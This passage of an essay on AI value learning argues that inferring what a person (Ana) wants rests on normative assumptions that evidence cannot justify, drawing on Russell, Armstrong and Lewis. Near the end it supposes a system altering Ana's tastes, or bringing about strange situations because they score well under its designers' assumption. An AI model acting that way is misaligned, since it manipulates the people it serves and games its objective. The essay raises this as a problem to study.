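Even if Ana has authority over it, a system that carries out her orders has also not learned what she values, so it can't act well where she has given no orders. It could combine obeying her with interpreting her by letting her decide how it does the interpreting. She could, for example, tell it to put her written instructions above what she says late at night. That would give her a say in the normative assumptions, though the system would still have to interpret what she told it.

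### Whether an obvious assumption is a problem

Russell's example represents a common response to the impossibility results, which is that all learning from evidence needs assumptions that the evidence doesn't justify. Physicists keep working although they can't prove that the laws of nature will hold tomorrow. On this view, if an assumption is obvious, engineers should build it in. Some of the assumptions above are very modest. To choose between the two solutions for Ana's friends, the observer needed only to believe that one of the friends was right more often than not.

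One reply is that these assumptions are obvious to people, but people have never had to write them all down. Armstrong's daughter, the Monopoly money and the social security number that raises a bid for chocolate each need a separate judgement, and nobody has a complete list. Language models weaken this reply considerably, because they seem to make many such judgements without a list.

Armstrong's other reply, about untypical situations, is harder to answer by pointing to language models. He notes that nobody has a definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future case. Assumptions that agree in ordinary life can conflict elsewhere. For example, it seems equally obvious that Ana wants what she asks for and that she wants what she will be glad to have had. In a café, both assumptions nearly always lead to the same drink. But if a system could alter her tastes so that she was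 glad of anything, the second assumption implies that it should do so at once, while the first implies that it should bring the tea she asked for.

Lewis thought that our everyday understanding of one another doesn't settle many strange cases like these, and that they aren't worth solving in advance because most will never arise. That is sensible advice for people interpreting their neighbours, but it is less reassuring if a system can bring such cases about and has a reason to, because they score well under whichever assumption its designers chose.

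A cautious designer could have the system act only where several obvious assumptions support the same action, and ask people about the rest. The system would then fail to do some things people would have welcomed. It would also rely on their answers about situations none of them has faced, where they are more likely than usual to be wrong about what they want.
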